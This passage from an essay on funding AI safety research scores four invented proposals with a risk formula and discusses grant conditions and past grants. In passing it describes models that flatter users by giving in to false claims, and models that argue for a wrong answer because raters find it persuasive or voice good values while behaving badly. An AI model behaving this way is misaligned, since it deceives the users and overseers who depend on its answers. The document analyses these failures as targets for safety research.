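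With so much money and so few grantmakers, funders will be tempted to have AI models do the first screening. The best model in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so most models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. Those models included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues point out were among the best on general tests of AI agents. A funder therefore can't assume that a model that does well at other work will judge safety proposals well.

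Funders should worry more about how the models failed than about their scores. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 pairs. A researcher who relabels product work as safety work will try to match the wording of the funder's call, and a screening model with this bias would probably reward that.

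### Four proposals

Four invented proposals show how the rules work in practice. Each would cost $2 million over two years.

- Preference dataset: a university group would pay people to compare 500,000 pairs of chatbot answers to everyday requests, then publish the comparisons for anyone to use.
- Uncheckable answers: researchers would train a model to give correct answers when its raters can't check them. They would use medical and scientific questions that specialists can answer and the raters can't, so that the specialists could measure whether the training had worked.
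- Written principles: philosophers, lawyers and machine-learning researchers would study what a document like Anthropic's constitution should tell a model to do when its user, its developer and the public want different things. They would train small open models on several versions and compare their behaviour.
- Sycophancy test: an independent group would build a benchmark of long conversations in which a user keeps disputing something true, to see when the model gives in.

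The decision formula is V = a₁·B·(1 − r) − a₂·K − W, where V is the net reduction in risk in percentage points. The inputs below are invented. Within each proposal, a₁ and a₂ are equal, because there is no obvious reason in any of the four cases to treat safety and acceleration differently.

| Proposal | B (risk removed) | r (lost to risk compensation) | K (risk added) | a₁ and a₂ (additionality) | W (misleading signals) | V |
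|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | 0.02 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Uncheckable answers | 0.15 | 40% | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.001 | +0.011 |
| Written principles | 0.04 | 20% | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.003 | +0.005 |
| Sycophancy test | 0.03 | 20% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.001 | +0.003 |

The preference dataset gets a low B because ordinary comparisons mostly fix failures that customers already notice. Its additionality is also low, since the leading companies have plenty of their own comparisons. Smaller developers would gain the most from it.

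Work on uncheckable answers has the largest B because it addresses hidden failures, which commercial pressure does little to fix. It also has the largest K, because companies would pay a great deal for a reliable way to reward correct answers in law, medicine or AI research. It would let them extend the training behind reasoning models to those fields.

The principles project would speed up AI very little. Its W is high because a company could cite the research as proof that its model has good values, even though Jose and Stastny found that a model can express reassuring opinions and still behave badly after further training. The sycophancy test would address a failure that companies already know about, so its additionality is modest. But AI agents can now search for ways to reduce a failure once a good benchmark measures it, so a better benchmark is more valuable than it used to be.

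These are one reviewer's possible verdicts under each rule:

| Rule | Preference dataset | Uncheckable answers | Written principles | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision formula | Reject | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| NSF: no safety gain mainly through standard metrics | Reject | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Open Philanthropy: competent violations | Reject | Unclear | Reject | Unclear |
| LTFF manager: targeted research | Reject | Fund | Fund | Fund |
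| X-risk sheet: balance of safety and capabilities | Reject | Unclear | Fund | Fund |
| AISI: research that would not otherwise occur | Fund | Fund | Fund | Unclear |

Only AISI's additionality rule favours the preference dataset. Companies keep their comparisons private, so a large public collection might well not exist without the grant. But most of its effects would happen anyway, because the companies can train on their own data. A reviewer who checks only whether the research would happen without the grant will overvalue work that duplicates what companies do in private. AISI also requires proposals to fit its remit, and would probably reject this one on that ground before considering additionality.

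The written-principles project fails Open Philanthropy's criterion because it wouldn't look for competent violations itself, although it could help researchers who do. They have to know what the developer forbids before they can find a violation, and a good set of principles makes that clearer. The criterion was meant for a particular area of research, so a funder who applied it to every proposal would reject some useful preparatory work. NSF's exclusion wouldn't affect the project, but NSF's other requirements might, because the team would have to turn "good principles" into a safety property that it could test.

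When answers can't be checked, the verdict depends on why the model is wrong. If it can't identify the safe drug, a more capable model may be able to, and Open Philanthropy would expect the mistake to go away. If it can identify the safe drug but argues for the other because raters find that argument more persuasive, greater capability could make the problem worse. A proposal should therefore include questions that the model answers correctly when rater approval isn't at stake. Researchers could then test whether training on approval makes it stop giving those correct answers. On the X-risk sheet, the project would do well for reducing dependence on fallible human supervision and badly for advancing reasoning.

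The sycophancy test doesn't quite fit Open Philanthropy's criterion, because a model that agrees with a false claim once isn't clearly pursuing a goal. But a funder who cares about the reason behind the criterion should still consider the test. In the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models were more sycophantic, so at least in those models, the failure was not going away as models became more capable. The test's designers should follow the Cooperative AI Foundation's advice and separate the desirable ability from the undesirable one. A model that changes its mind when the user gives good evidence should score better than one that never changes its mind.

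The ranking by V is fragile. If every K in the table were twice as large, uncheckable answers would go from the best of the four to the worst:

| Proposal | V with K as above | V with K doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Uncheckable answers | +0.011 | −0.013 |
| Written principles | +0.005 | +0.004 |
| Sycophancy test | +0.003 | +0.002 |

Making many grants doesn't fully protect a funder against this. One LTFF manager compared grants to flips of a coin slightly biased towards heads, where enough independent flips will almost certainly give a positive total. But the manager pointed out that grants often rest on the same view of the world, so they aren't independent, and that a single very bad grant can wipe out the gains from the others. A funder who has underestimated K for one project on uncheckable answers has probably underestimated it for other such projects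 too.

### Grant conditions that change the verdict

Publication helps the sycophancy test only if the group keeps some questions private. If it publishes everything, developers can train on the test until their scores improve, whether or not their models behave better with real users. Suppose the public trusts those scores, and W rises from 0.001 to 0.005 as a result. V then falls from +0.003 to −0.001, and the grant does slight harm. If the group keeps some questions private and replaces them regularly, the scores remain informative, and the group can still publish its methods and results.

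For uncheckable answers, the funder might want the researchers to publish the test and any failures they find, but share the training recipe only with people working on safety. This would also reduce the benefit, because fewer people could build on the method. Suppose it lowers a₁ from 0.4 to 0.3 and a₂ from 0.4 to 0.2. V is then +0.014 with the original K and +0.002 with the doubled one, so the project is worth funding in either case. The condition wouldn't work if companies could easily reconstruct the recipe from the published results. Academic researchers may also refuse it, since their careers depend on publishing.

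Milestones are useful when a funder expects to learn something during the project. AISI normally pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones, though it may pay in advance in exceptional cases. A small group without savings would probably need payment in advance. For the project on uncheckable answers, a good one-year milestone would be to compare how much the method improves answers that raters can check and answers that they can't. If it improved only the answers that raters can check, the researchers would have made a better product but learned little about oversight.

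Suppose K for this project is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12, which averages to the 0.06 in the table. V is +0.035 in the good case and −0.013 in the bad one, an average of +0.011. If the first year reveals which case is true, the funder can stop the bad project after half its effects have occurred, which limits the loss to 0.0065. The average V rises to about +0.014, and the funder saves $1 million half the time. This works only if the milestone comes before the researchers publish the method, because publication can't be undone. The agreement could also let the funder move the money to a harder problem if a company adopts the method before the grant ends.

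Outside evaluation would help the written-principles project most. The funder could pay a separate group to test whether the trained models, working as agents, follow the principles when breaking them would help with the task. Asking the models what they believe wouldn't be enough. If the evaluation made it harder for a company to exaggerate the results, and so lowered W from 0.003 to 0.001, V would rise from +0.005 to +0.007. The evaluation might also show that the principles have no effect on behaviour, in which case the funder should reduce B and probably not renew the grant.

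The same conditions wouldn't justify funding the preference dataset. Even if it caused no acceleration, its safety benefit would only cancel the harm from misleading signals, and V would be zero. The group would have to collect different data. It could pay specialists to find answers that ordinary raters approve of but that contain serious errors, and publish those answers as a test of whether a model or training method can catch the errors. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for this kind of research, on tasks that people struggle to evaluate because of limited expertise, time or money.

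A funder can also ask for a say in how the recipient is run. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Other backers had already pledged $1 billion, so the money added little. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. In the formula, nearly all of B would have come from the board seat, while the money could support any of OpenAI's work, including capabilities research. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year before OpenAI released InstructGPT and ChatGPT. If a grant depends on influence, the funder should estimate whether that influence will last until the research becomes a product.
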